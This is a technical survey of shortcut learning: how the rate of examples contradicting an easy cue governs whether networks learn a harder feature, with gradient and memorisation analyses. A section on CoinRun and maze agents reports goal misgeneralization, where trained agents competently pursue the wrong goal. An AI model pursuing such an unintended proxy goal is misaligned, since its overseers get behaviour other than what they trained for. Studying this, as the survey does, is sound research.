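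The amount of information the difficult feature could add does not explain why the two experiments came out so differently, because it was almost the same in both. Hermann and Lampinen made the two features fail independently, so with the easy feature at 80%, the difficult one could still supply 0.36 bits per example. The figure was 0.39 bits for the coloured digits at 95% agreement, where decoded accuracy was 91.6%.

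However, the training sets differed greatly in size, so the total remaining information is about 92 bits for the 256 binary examples and about 21,000 bits for the coloured digits. On Marty and colleagues' compression account, this total limits how complex a feature can be and still be worth using. The exclusive-or is also harder to find. Before training, a decoder could recover the easy feature with about 75% accuracy but did no better than chance on the exclusive-or.

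The network sometimes learned the easy feature first and then relied on it less. When the easy feature's predictivity was 65%, its use and decodability rose sharply at first, then declined as the network learned the difficult feature, though neither fell to chance. The easy feature was wrong often enough that the network could still improve by learning the difficult one.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained image networks on drawings that varied in shape, colour and texture, and this time they compared decoding with an untrained network. When one feature set the label and a second matched it on up to 90% of images, training always made the feature that set the label easier to decode. When colour and shape matched perfectly, training made shape harder to decode from two of the three layers they examined. For these images, a conflict rate of 10% was enough to prevent this. The binary task therefore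 shows what can happen with a difficult feature and few examples, but an easy cue that is 80% predictive will not always lead to the same outcome.

### Moving the coin

A similar experiment comes from reinforcement learning, where a network called an agent chooses actions instead of labels, and training adjusts its weights to increase the reward it receives. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that keep their skills in a new situation but use them to reach the wrong goal. In one example, the platform game CoinRun, the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so going right works as well as going to the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

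Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often the trained agents missed it and ran to the end. Agents trained with the coin moved in more levels made this mistake even less often.

The effective conflict rate was probably below 2%, because an agent that ignores the coin can still run into it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin always at the end collected a moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. This was only 3.63 points above the baseline, and the paper suggests that the difference may come just from avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. If Langosco and colleagues' agents were similar, ignoring the coin would have lost them the reward in only about 0.8% of training levels, which is close to the 1% conflict rate that was enough in the stacked images.

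How far the coin moves may matter as well as how often. An independent replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of levels in which the coin moved. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. Most of those training levels contradicted the rule "go to the end", but only by a short distance.

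Small displacements had less effect in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

Neither study tested shares of contradicting examples between zero and 2%. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) covered this range with three new maze games, in which 0.001% to 10% of training levels contradicted the easy goal. The cheese is usually in the top left corner in the first game and usually on a dish in the second. In the third, the agent earns rewards by opening chests with keys, and keys are usually scarce, so collecting as many as possible is a good strategy.

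With ordinary training, the share of contradicting levels needed to stop agents from following the easy goal varied between games, so the 2% result from CoinRun is not a general threshold. It was about 10% in the corner game and the key game, but only about 1% in the dish game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that the agents following the easy goal were still competent. These agents did well on the usual levels, and on the contradicting ones they went to the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys.

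The share of contradicting levels needed also rose when more input channels marked the easy cue, although the extra channels did not change how well the cue predicted the reward. In the dish game, six of the agent's input channels marked the dish's position and only one marked the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used only one channel for the dish, ordinary training became fairly robust even with very few contradicting levels. Adding channels made agents much more likely to go for the dish.

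Longer training helped only a little. In the dish game, agents trained with 0.1% contradicting levels gradually stopped following the dish when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares, agents trained for 1.5 billion steps still did worse than agents trained for 200 million steps with most of the methods that favour informative levels.

Those methods estimate how far the agent's reward on each level falls short of the best possible reward, and train more often on levels with a large shortfall. An agent that ignores the cheese has a large shortfall on levels where the cheese has moved, so it trains on those levels more often. In the corner game, every such method worked when 1% of the original levels contradicted the easy cue. The strongest version could calculate the best possible reward exactly and make altered copies of useful levels. It worked in all three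 games at every share above zero that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Selection can fail when the estimates are poor. In the key game, one method that estimated the best possible reward from the agent's own past results did worse than ordinary training. When no training levels contradicted the easy goal, there were none to select, and agents learned the intended goal only if the method could create contradicting levels itself, for example by moving the cheese.

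## Why does the rate of contradicting examples matter so much?

If the easy cue is always right, a network can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident in it, and the gradient for the harder feature fades. Contradicting examples increase the loss when the network is too confident, which limits its confidence and preserves some of that gradient. Qiu and colleagues calculated how much remains and found that it depends only on the agreement rate r.

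### How much gradient the easy cue leaves

The inputs are lists of numbers, each +1 or -1. The harder feature is the parity of one group of these numbers and always gives the label. The easy cue is the parity of a smaller group and matches the label on a fraction r of examples.

Suppose the network has learned the easy cue and nothing else. It gives probability p to the class that the cue indicates, so its average loss is

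-r log p - (1 - r) log(1 - p).

Suppose a feature indicates the correct class in a fraction r of examples, and a network using only that feature gives the indicated class probability p. The average cross-entropy loss is lowest when p = r. The network's output score is the logarithm of the odds, so the best score for the indicated class is log(r/(1 - r)). At r = 95%, this is log 19, or about 2.94.

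The gradient multiplier, one minus the probability of the correct label, is then 1 - r on agreeing examples and r on conflicting ones. At r = 95%, a conflicting example has 19 times the weight of an agreeing one, but there are 19 times as many agreeing examples, so the two groups have the same total weight, r(1 - r).

The agreeing examples push the network to rely more on the easy cue and the conflicting ones push it to rely less, so these pushes cancel. The harder feature is right in both groups, so the pushes towards it add up to 2r(1 - r). If the cue had nothing to do with the label, r would be 0.5 and the sum would be 0.5. Relative to that case, the gradient towards the harder feature is

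4r(1 - r).

| Agreement rate r | Conflict rate q | Best score from the easy cue | Multiplier, agreeing examples | Multiplier, conflicting examples | Relative gradient towards the harder feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2.20 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 4.60 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0% | no limit | 0 | no such examples | 0 |

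At r = 0.99, the conflicting 1% of examples supply half of the remaining gradient. The agreeing examples supply the other half, but only because the conflicting ones keep the network from becoming certain. When conflicting examples are rare, the relative gradient is close to 4q, so halving their number roughly halves the gradient. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al.) describes the case in the last row.

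The slowdown is worst at the start. As the network learns the harder feature, it relies less on the easy cue, and the best score for the cue falls. At r = 0.95, Qiu and colleagues' formula for this later stage puts the relative gradient at 0.37 once the harder feature alone would make the network 88% confident. That is about twice the starting value of 0.19. If the network becomes very confident in the harder feature, the relative gradient approaches 0.44, the square root of its starting value.

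However, the easy cue does not drop out of the solution. Qiu and colleagues write that its ideal weight would reach zero if the network could become infinitely confident in the harder feature. But for any large finite confidence, the score for the easy cue that minimizes their loss is about half of log(r/(1 - r)), which is 1.47 at r = 0.95. In their experiments, when r was around 0.6, networks gradually lost the easy cue from their internal features after learning the harder one. When r was high, they kept it through long training, even with a penalty on large weights.

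Retraining the last layer lowers the weight on those leftover features. In a network trained on parities, the last-layer weights of the neurons for the harder feature were about 1.6 times as large as those of the neurons for the easy cue. Retraining on balanced data raised this ratio to 57, while retraining on the original correlated data raised it only to 3.6.

The factor 4r(1 - r) is exact only at an idealized moment in training, when one part of the network has learned the easy cue as well as possible and the rest still outputs almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues did not prove how training reaches that point or what happens in every later step.

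### From a weaker gradient to a longer training time

If learning time were inversely proportional to the gradient, the harder feature would take 1.6 times as long to learn at r = 0.8 as without the correlation, 2.8 times as long at 0.9, 5.3 times at 0.95 and 25 times at 0.99.

In 2024, Qiu and colleagues measured how long a small network of 100 hidden neurons took to reach 97.5% accuracy on data in which the cue carried no information. They trained it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each update from a small random batch, and drew new examples for every batch. The time hardly changed until r reached about 0.8, then rose sharply. Even at r = 0.99, the network eventually learned the harder feature perfectly.

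Some of this apparent threshold may come from the shape of the formula, which is nearly flat around r = 0.5 and steep near 1. Qiu and colleagues suggest two other causes. One is that the network comes to rely on the easy cue only if it initially learns that cue faster than the harder feature. Before the network has learned anything, the gradient towards the cue is proportional to 2r - 1, so a weakly correlated cue may be the slower of the two to learn at first.

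Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, proved a condition of the same form for a very wide network that behaves almost linearly in its weights. The easy cue dominates early training if its strength times 2r - 1, where r is the agreement rate, exceeds the strength of the harder feature. A cue 1.25 times as strong as the harder feature needs an agreement rate above 90%, while a cue ten times as strong only needs a rate above 55%. Qiu and colleagues often paired parities of four and ten numbers, whose initial gradients are very unequal. The easy cue should dominate early training there even at agreement rates barely above 50%, so this competition probably doesn't explain a threshold near 80%.

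They also suggest that high agreement makes it harder for neurons to stop responding to the easy cue. They show that, under some conditions, a neuron devoted to the cue receives no gradient towards the harder feature. The network must then learn the harder feature with other neurons, and a small network may not have enough of them.

The cue slowed learning most when it was much simpler than the harder feature, but it still slowed learning when the two were almost equally complex. Qiu and colleagues also tested staircase functions, which are easier than parities because the network can learn them one term at a time. A staircase adds up x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, and the label depends on whether the sum is negative. Networks learned the easy and the harder staircase at the same time. The factor 4r(1 - r) assumes an idealized moment when the network has completely learned one feature and not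 yet begun the other, which never quite happens with staircases.

The result at r = 0.99 required unlimited data. When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 20,000 or 40,000 parity examples, a strong correlation left many networks with poor accuracy on the harder feature, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. They found smaller but clear losses in two cases where the easy cue was itself fairly difficult. The table gives accuracy on balanced test data.

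| Training data | No correlation | With the easy cue | With the easy cue, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 staircase examples, r = 0.9 | 88% | 78% | 81% |
| Cats and dogs stacked with cars and trucks, r = 0.95 | 85% | 69% | 78% |

Retraining recovered only part of the loss, so the networks had also represented the harder feature less well. A network can fit a fixed training set by memorizing the few contradicting examples, which then no longer produce a gradient. When every batch contains new data, the network keeps receiving contradicting examples that it has not memorized.

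The effect of the agreement rate also depends on earlier training. On stacked digits and vehicles, the rate had little effect on networks pretrained on ImageNet but a larger effect on networks that started from random weights. A pretrained network already has features that help with the vehicles, so it is less affected when the easy cue reduces the gradient.

### An exclusive-or against a single number

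*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar, analyses a longer stretch of training, starting from random weights. It uses λ for the conflict rate q, whereas Qiu and colleagues use λ for the agreement rate r.

Each example is a list of d numbers, each +1 or -1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, +1 if they differ and -1 if they match. The third number is the easy cue and equals the label on a fraction 1 - q of examples. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has one hidden layer, and SGD trains both layers on a new batch at every step.

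In a very short phase at the start of training, each neuron's weight on the cue takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight. From then on, every neuron that responds to the cue pushes the prediction towards the class the cue indicates.

The weight on the cue then grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to 1/2 - q. The XOR weights can also grow exponentially, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d, so they fall far behind. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions follow the cue on almost every input.

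The last phase takes up most of the training. The network is now confident on the agreeing examples, which slows the growth of the cue's weight. As its confidence increases, the gradient towards the XOR also shrinks, so the XOR weights grow more and more slowly.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the network follows the easy cue if the conflict rate falls towards zero faster than 1/log d as d increases. The proof also assumes small starting weights, a sufficiently wide network and large batches. With high probability, accuracy approaches 100% on agreeing examples and 0% on conflicting ones after a number of steps proportional to log d divided by the learning rate. Without the cue, the network would learn the XOR in that many steps. The theorem therefore proves that the cue delays learning the XOR beyond the usual training time, but it doesn't cover what happens if training continues.

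Only the last phase of the proof requires the conflict rate q to vanish. If q is constant, the cue's weight stops growing once the network's confidence in the cue reaches about 1 - q, the same limit that Qiu and colleagues derived. The gradient towards the XOR then stops shrinking, and the XOR weights can catch up.

LaBonte and Muthukumar tested this in simulations but did not prove it for the full network. In a run with d = 100, ten neurons and a conflict rate of 10%, the XOR weights stayed small while the cue's weight kept rising. At higher conflict rates, the cue's weight rose and then fell, and several neurons began to learn the XOR at around step 500. The neurons divided into one set for the XOR and another for the cue, and the network never completely lost the cue. The 10% conflict rate is below 1/log 100, which is about 0.22, but the theorem describes what happens as d grows and gives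 no exact cut-off for any given d.

They also proved a result about simplified equations for a single neuron. These equations start with the cue's weight at its limit and ignore the effect of the XOR weight on the network's confidence while the XOR weight is small. The XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

2q(1 - q) log((1 - q)/q).

The first part, 2q(1 - q), is the total weight of the examples that push the network towards the harder feature, as in Qiu and colleagues' calculation. The logarithm is the square of the neuron's output weight. The output weight has grown along with the neuron's weight on the cue, and it now amplifies the gradient reaching the XOR weight.

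The next table shows this rate and how long the XOR weight, starting at 0.001, takes to overtake the cue's weight. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Conflict rate q | Relative gradient, 4q(1 - q) | Growth rate of the XOR weight | Time to overtake the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.28 | 27 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.014 | 571 |

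With a learning rate of 0.05, the last column corresponds to about 370 steps at a 10% conflict rate and 11,400 steps at 0.1%. The growth rate falls less steeply than the gradient in the second column because a more reliable cue leaves the neuron with a larger output weight.

The formula is a reasonable guide when conflicts are rare, but it stops making sense when they are common and the cue is therefore weak. It peaks at a conflict rate of about 18% and falls to zero at 50%, although the XOR should be easiest to learn when the cue is useless. This happens because the simplified neuron gets its output weight only from the cue.

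The full analysis is also limited to networks with one hidden layer, binary inputs, one cue and data that never repeats.

### How much data makes the harder feature worth using?

The gradient calculations concern training time, and they assume that the supply of examples is unlimited. Marty and colleagues ask instead which feature a network will use after training to convergence on a fixed number of examples, N. Their compression account treats the network as an ideal compressor, for which a complex feature pays off once it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the rule. The extra bits for the rule are fixed, while the savings grow in proportion to N, so the switch comes at

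N = extra bits for the complex rule / bits saved per label.

If the harder feature is always right, using it saves the bits per label that are still needed once the easy cue is known. The next table shows this calculation for a harder feature that takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the easy cue.

| Conflict rate q | Bits saved per label | Examples needed before switching | Contradicting examples among them |
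|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | 4,300 | 430 |
| 5% | 0.286 | 7,000 | 350 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 25,000 | 250 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 175,000 | 175 |
| 0% | 0 | never | none |

The total number of examples needed rises fortyfold between the first and fourth rows, but the number of contradicting examples falls by more than half. When contradicting examples are rare, each one takes more bits to record because the cue's prediction is more confident. On this account, a few hundred contradicting examples can be enough at any of these rates, and a low rate is a problem mainly because only a large dataset contains that many.

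To test the theory, Marty and colleagues measured the description length of a feature. They trained networks on larger and larger datasets in which only that feature was informative, and added up how much worse each network predicted new labels than the final one did. A feature that networks learn from few examples therefore has a short description. Description length measured this way depends on the network and the training method, as availability does.

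The main task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is 5 or higher. In the first experiment, the digit's shape always gave the answer, and its colour, the easier cue, had a conflict rate of 25%. Small fully connected networks were trained on sets of many sizes, then tested with either the shapes or the colours shuffled to see which feature they relied on more. The networks relied on colour when the training set was small and switched to shape close to the predicted size. When colour was less reliable, they switched at a smaller training set size, as the formula predicts.

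More data had the opposite effect in a second experiment. Shape now gave the right label on only 85% of images, and colour was useless on its own because it indicated opposite labels in the two halves of the data. A pattern at the edge of each image showed which half it came from, so a network that memorized all 100 patterns could combine them with colour to get every label right. Networks relied on shape when the training set was of intermediate size and on the patterns when it was larger. If the patterns later changed, the networks trained on more data would do worse. More data helps a network learn the intended feature only if that feature saves more bits than the shortcut.

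Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is strong evidence for the trade-off, although the prediction itself depends on training. It uses how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature separately to predict which one it will use when both are present.

The observed switches were also gradual, whereas the ideal compressor switches rules all at once. Marty and colleagues compare only rules that use separate sets of features, but a real network can mix them. Their tests cover small networks and simple images.

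The theory may explain why pretraining helped in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. A pretrained network already contains part of the description of the harder feature, so it has fewer bits left to add and needs fewer contradicting examples to justify adding them. But the theory has no term for training time, so it makes the same prediction for five passes through the data as for 500. The gradient calculations suggest that the number of passes matters a great deal when contradicting examples are rare.

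### Does the optimizer change the outcome?

How much a small gradient slows learning depends on the optimizer. SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a gradient 25 times smaller produces steps 25 times smaller. Adam, the most widely used alternative, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight with a small but steady gradient can still move quickly. This should offset part of the slowdown from a strong cue, though random differences between batches also increase the typical gradient size, which limits the benefit.

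Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found that networks learn more of the harder feature when trained with Adam than with SGD. They tested this on images of stacked digits and vehicles, where the digit matched the label in 95% of training images.

| Worst-group accuracy | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
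| Last layer retrained | 71.0% | 84.7% |

With the Adam optimizer, the network represented the vehicles better and used them more, but it still relied mainly on the digit.

The gain was larger on staircase functions like those Qiu and colleagues introduced, with r = 0.9 and a very simple easy cue. Switching from SGD to Adam raised decoded accuracy for the harder feature from 76% to 94% and lowered it for the easy cue from 89% to 68%. Vasudeva and colleagues compared the networks at similar training losses, so Adam's advantage does not come just from fitting the data faster. Adam also gave better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets.

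Their proof points to a cause other than fading gradients. In it, the data are points in a plane, with one class in a single cluster on the left and the other in two clusters on the right, one high and one low. Horizontal position separates the classes fairly well, but adding vertical position improves accuracy. They proved that gradient descent produces a straight boundary that depends only on horizontal position. A simplified form of Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, produces a bent boundary that depends on both.

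The proof uses a loss with the same slope on every example, so confidence in one feature can't reduce the gradient for the other. The difference arises because sign-based steps are the same size in both directions, even when one gradient is smaller. Adam may therefore both reduce the easy cue's head start and compensate for the weaker gradient later.

It is less clear whether this helps when the cue is never wrong. Vasudeva and colleagues put a small coloured patch on handwritten digits so that its colour always matched the class, then swapped the colours at test time. Accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. Shah and colleagues tried three optimizers on artificial data, and with all three the networks relied completely on the simple feature. The patch experiment used zeros against ones and twos, which are much easier to tell apart than the slab features, so the gap in difficulty that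 Adam had to close was smaller.

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that larger learning rates consistently made networks rely less on the easy cue. They tested artificial data, altered images and natural photographs, and the effect held for different architectures and optimizers. Conflict rates were 2.5% for coloured digits and for pairs of digits, and 10% for parities and for a ten-class version of the stacked images.

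Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes on conflicting examples. Qiu and colleagues' calculation shows why such mistakes could help. Suppose r = 0.95 and large steps have made the network 99% confident in the cue instead of 95%. The agreeing examples now have a total weight of 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.01, and the conflicting ones 0.05 × 0.99, or about 0.05. Their pushes on the easy cue no longer cancel, so training reduces the network's reliance on it.

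In the same calculation, overconfidence does not directly help the network learn the harder feature. The total push towards that feature is the sum of the two weights, which falls from 0.095 to 0.059 when the network becomes overconfident. If large learning rates also speed up learning of the harder feature, the cause must be the larger steps themselves or changes in the network that this calculation leaves out.

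## Does it matter whether the cue is wrong, ambiguous or missing?

An easy cue with 95% predictivity can be wrong on 5% of examples, or unreadable or missing on 10% of them. The gradient calculations so far cover only the first case. If the cue is never wrong when it can be read, the harder feature can add less information (0.1 bits per example instead of 0.286), and the gradient for learning that feature is also weaker.

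Suppose a network has learned only a cue that is correct on 90% of examples and uninformative on the other 10%. On the 90%, the network is certain and correct, so the gradient multiplier is zero. On the 10%, it gives each class a probability of 50%, so the multiplier is 0.5. The average push towards the harder feature is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, compared with 0.5 without a cue. This gives a relative gradient of 0.10, the same as the share of examples on which the cue is uninformative. A cue that is wrong on 5% of examples gives a relative gradient of 0.19.

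Marty and colleagues' compression account gives a similar ranking. A harder feature that takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the easy cue becomes worth using after 7,000 examples if the cue is wrong on 5% of them, but only after 20,000 if the cue is unreadable on 10%. Blurred and missing cues are equivalent in both calculations.

### Networks that memorised what the cue left over

Shah and colleagues tested an ambiguous cue in 2020, using 40,000 artificial examples of 50 numbers each. One number was a noisy linear feature. Its sign gave the label on 90% of examples, and on the other 10% it fell in a narrow band around zero, regardless of the label. Each of the other 49 numbers was a seven-slab feature that predicted the label on every example.

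They trained six small networks, with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 neurons. For each network they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight penalty, and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. Accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9% on the training examples but 94.0% to 94.9% on the test examples. Scrambling the linear feature lowered test accuracy to just under 50%, so the networks made no measurable use of the slabs. When trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature, networks learned the slabs and reached about 100% test accuracy.

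The gap between training and test accuracy is a sign of memorisation, in which a network fits individual training examples through details that do not carry over to new ones. About 4,000 training examples fell in the ambiguous band, and a threshold at zero gets about 2,000 of them wrong. A network with 99.9% training accuracy gets only about 40 wrong, so it must have fitted nearly all of those 2,000 in some way that did not help with new examples in the band, where its accuracy stayed near chance.

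Two results support this reading. The smallest network had the lowest training accuracy, which Shah and colleagues attribute to a lack of capacity. When they penalised large weights more strongly than in their main search, training accuracy fell to 95%, the same as test accuracy.

### Why did the stacked images turn out differently?

Networks learned the harder feature in the stacked images when the digit was right 95% of the time. The table compares those images with the noisy linear feature and with a second version of that feature in which half the values were ambiguous.

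| Easy cue | Remaining information | Relative gradient | Harder feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear feature, ambiguous on 10% | 0.1 bits | 0.10 | Not used |
| Linear feature, ambiguous on 50% | 0.5 bits | 0.50 | Not used |
| Digit, wrong on 5% | 0.286 bits | 0.19 | Learned |
| Digit, wrong on 1% | 0.081 bits | 0.04 | Learned |

The amount of information remaining per example does not explain the difference. Networks learned the vehicles when the digit left only 0.081 bits, but ignored the slabs when the linear feature left 0.5. The networks that ignored the slabs reached 75% test accuracy, the most the linear feature alone allows. Combining up to ten of them did not help, because they all misclassified the same examples. But Shah and colleagues deliberately used a smaller training set for this version of the slab experiment, so the total remaining information may not have been larger than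 with the vehicles.

Too little training time is also an unlikely cause. The networks on the noisy linear data could train for up to 10 million updates, or 1,000 to 64,000 passes through the data, compared with 500 passes for the stacked images. But training stopped early if the loss fell below 0.01, which a network could achieve by memorising the ambiguous examples.

A more plausible reason is that the slabs are harder to learn from the examples that still provide a gradient. Once a network has learned the linear feature, those are mainly the 4,000 ambiguous examples, so it has to learn the slabs from a tenth of the original data. In a related dataset with only 20 features, Shah and colleagues found that 6,000 examples were enough for much wider networks to learn seven-slab features. Networks they trained on a small set containing only five-slab features overfitted and reached about 75%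 on test data. These results suggest that 4,000 examples may be too few, but no experiment varied the difficulty of the slabs while keeping the noisy cue fixed.

Memorisation may also have removed the remaining gradient before the networks could learn the slabs. An ambiguous example should be easier to memorise than a conflicting one, because the cue gives it a score near zero. To fit a conflicting example, a network must overcome a confident score for the wrong class, about 2.94 when the cue is right 95% of the time. Neither experiment measured this difference, which follows from the calculation.

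The run with a stronger weight penalty suggests that memorisation is not the only reason the networks failed to learn the slabs. The penalty stopped them from memorising the leftover examples, but test accuracy stayed at 95%, so they still did not learn the slabs. The penalty may also have stopped them from learning the slabs, since a boundary with six pieces needs large weights too. Networks trained on the slabs alone could learn them at the largest penalty in the main search, but Shah and colleagues do not report whether they could at the stronger penalties.

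The photographs contained at least as much individual detail to memorise as a list of 50 numbers. The outcome probably depends on whether memorising is easier than learning the harder feature. Learning to recognise vehicles may be easier than memorising for a convolutional network, but learning the harder feature may not be easier for a small network with 49 rotated slab features.

### Is memorisation enough to stop the harder feature?

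Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) test this more directly in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. Their artificial examples contain a harder feature, an easy cue with a 90% agreement rate, and a list of random numbers unique to each example. They multiply the cue by five so that the network learns it first.

When the random numbers were negligible, the model first learned the cue, then shifted its boundary to the harder feature and classified new conflicting examples correctly. When the random numbers were large enough to identify individual examples, the model used them to fit the conflicting training examples, and the training loss fell to zero without the boundary ever shifting. The agreement rate and the two features were the same in both cases, so in this setting the opportunity to memorise determined whether the boundary shifted.

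Bayat and colleagues also proved this for a linear model with a very small weight penalty and a very large training set. If the cue is strong enough and there are enough random numbers, the model classifies every training example correctly but follows the cue on almost every new one. This can happen even when the agreement rate is barely above 50%. Without the random numbers, the same model relies on the harder feature alone.

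The compression account leaves out memorisation because storing a label takes about as many bits as it saves, so an ideal compressor gains nothing by doing it. Gradient training has no built-in penalty for the bits used to store labels.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) proposes that, when a network is large enough to fit every example and two features are equally easy to learn, training favours the feature that leaves fewer examples to memorise. The networks used the linear feature, even though it left about 2,000 examples to memorise and the slabs would have left none. The rule therefore can't be extended to features of very different difficulty.

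The evidence from Waterbirds is less direct. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much the network's confidence on each training image depended on having trained on that image. The estimates were higher for birds on mismatched backgrounds, as would be expected if the network had memorised them. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) attributes such memorisation to a small share of a network's neurons.

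Bayat and colleagues then changed the training method to discourage memorisation. They first obtained a prediction for each training image from a network that had not trained on it. During the main training run, they raised the loss on images for which this prediction was wrong and lowered it on the rest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA, and the signs of memorisation on Waterbirds weakened. However, the method also gives more weight to images that contradict the cue, which could improve the results even if memorisation were not the problem.

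### Why memorising can take smaller weights

Memorisation does not require an enormous network. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Puli, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples. One input was the label itself, written as +1 or -1. Another was a cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large as the label input. The other 298 were random noise.

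The model could have classified everything with a single weight. After 50,000 passes, its training accuracy was 100% and its loss was around one billionth, but it was right on only about 30% of new examples that contradicted the cue. It had used the noise to fit the training examples that contradicted the cue.

The explanation depends on the size of the weights. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, long training with cross-entropy moves it towards the max-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gives every example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label. A cue ten times as large needs a tenth of the weight to produce the same score. The model still has to correct the examples where the cue contradicts the label, but small weights on many noise inputs can do that. Together, the cue and the noise can require smaller weights than the harder feature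 would.

Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution relies more on the cue than on the harder feature if the cue is large enough, fewer than a tenth of the examples contradict it, and there are enough noise inputs. More contradicting examples require more noise inputs, so rare contradictions are easier to memorise. They also proved that a linear model with fewer weights than examples relies only on the harder feature if it must give every example the same score in favour of its label. Loss functions that encourage equal scores reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

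A related effect can occur even when the harder feature is spread over many inputs. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) classified handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, using thousands of random features of each image and a cue. They found that fitting larger training sets takes larger weights, perhaps because these sets include more unusual digits. Using the cue for most images and the digit shapes only for the few that contradict it therefore takes smaller weights than using the shapes for all of them. They call this a geometric skew. As the agreement rate rose from 50% to 100%, the max-margin solution became steadily less accurate on test images where the cue always pointed to the wrong class. Longer training can't remove this problem, because training approaches the max-margin solution in the limit.

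### Why reliance on the cue fades so slowly

Gradient descent can keep relying on a partly predictive cue for a long time, even when there is no noise to memorise and the max-margin solution ignores the cue. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. They studied it in a linear model with two inputs of equal size: the harder feature, which always equals the label, and a cue with agreement rate r. They used an exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy once predictions are confident.

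Let h be the weight on the harder feature and c the weight on the cue. The model's score in favour of the correct label is h + c on agreeing examples and h - c on conflicting ones. If both weights start at zero, then after training time t

h + c = log(1 + 2rt) and h - c = log(1 + 2qt),

where q is the conflict rate. At the start, the cue's weight grows 2r - 1 times as fast as the harder feature's. Later, the pushes on the cue from agreeing and conflicting examples balance.

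The cue's weight rises towards half of log(r/q) and never falls. This limit is 1.47 at r = 0.95, the same leftover score that Qiu and colleagues' formula gives. The cue becomes less important only because the other weight grows, and it grows logarithmically because the gradient shrinks as the loss does. The table shows the ratio c/h.

| Agreement rate r | t = 10 | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
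| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

At r = 0.95, increasing the training time t from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only about halves the ratio. The ratio would not reach 0.05 until t was about 14 trillion.

This leftover reliance causes no errors on examples like those in training. The score on conflicting examples, log(1 + 2qt), is positive as soon as training begins, so the model classifies all of them correctly. A stronger conflicting cue at test time can cause errors, but at r = 0.95 and t = 1,000 it must be about four times as strong as in training to change the answer. In photographs, an ordinary background might be enough when the bird is hard to make out.

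To test for statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues had to rule out geometric skew. They took 30,000 handwritten digits and made two copies of each, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They built a second dataset by repeating the matching images until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Repeating an image does not change which boundaries separate the classes or the size of their margins, so the two datasets differed only in how often the images appeared.

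A fully connected network trained on the second dataset was more vulnerable to changes in the cue's strength and in its relation to the label. The same was true of a larger network on small colour photographs marked with coloured lines. In one of those tests, even the network trained on the balanced dataset was not completely robust, so the vulnerability probably had other causes as well.

### When a feature is missing from most examples

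If one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some, the rarer one is at a disadvantage. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, and Pezeshki and colleagues developed the idea further two years later.

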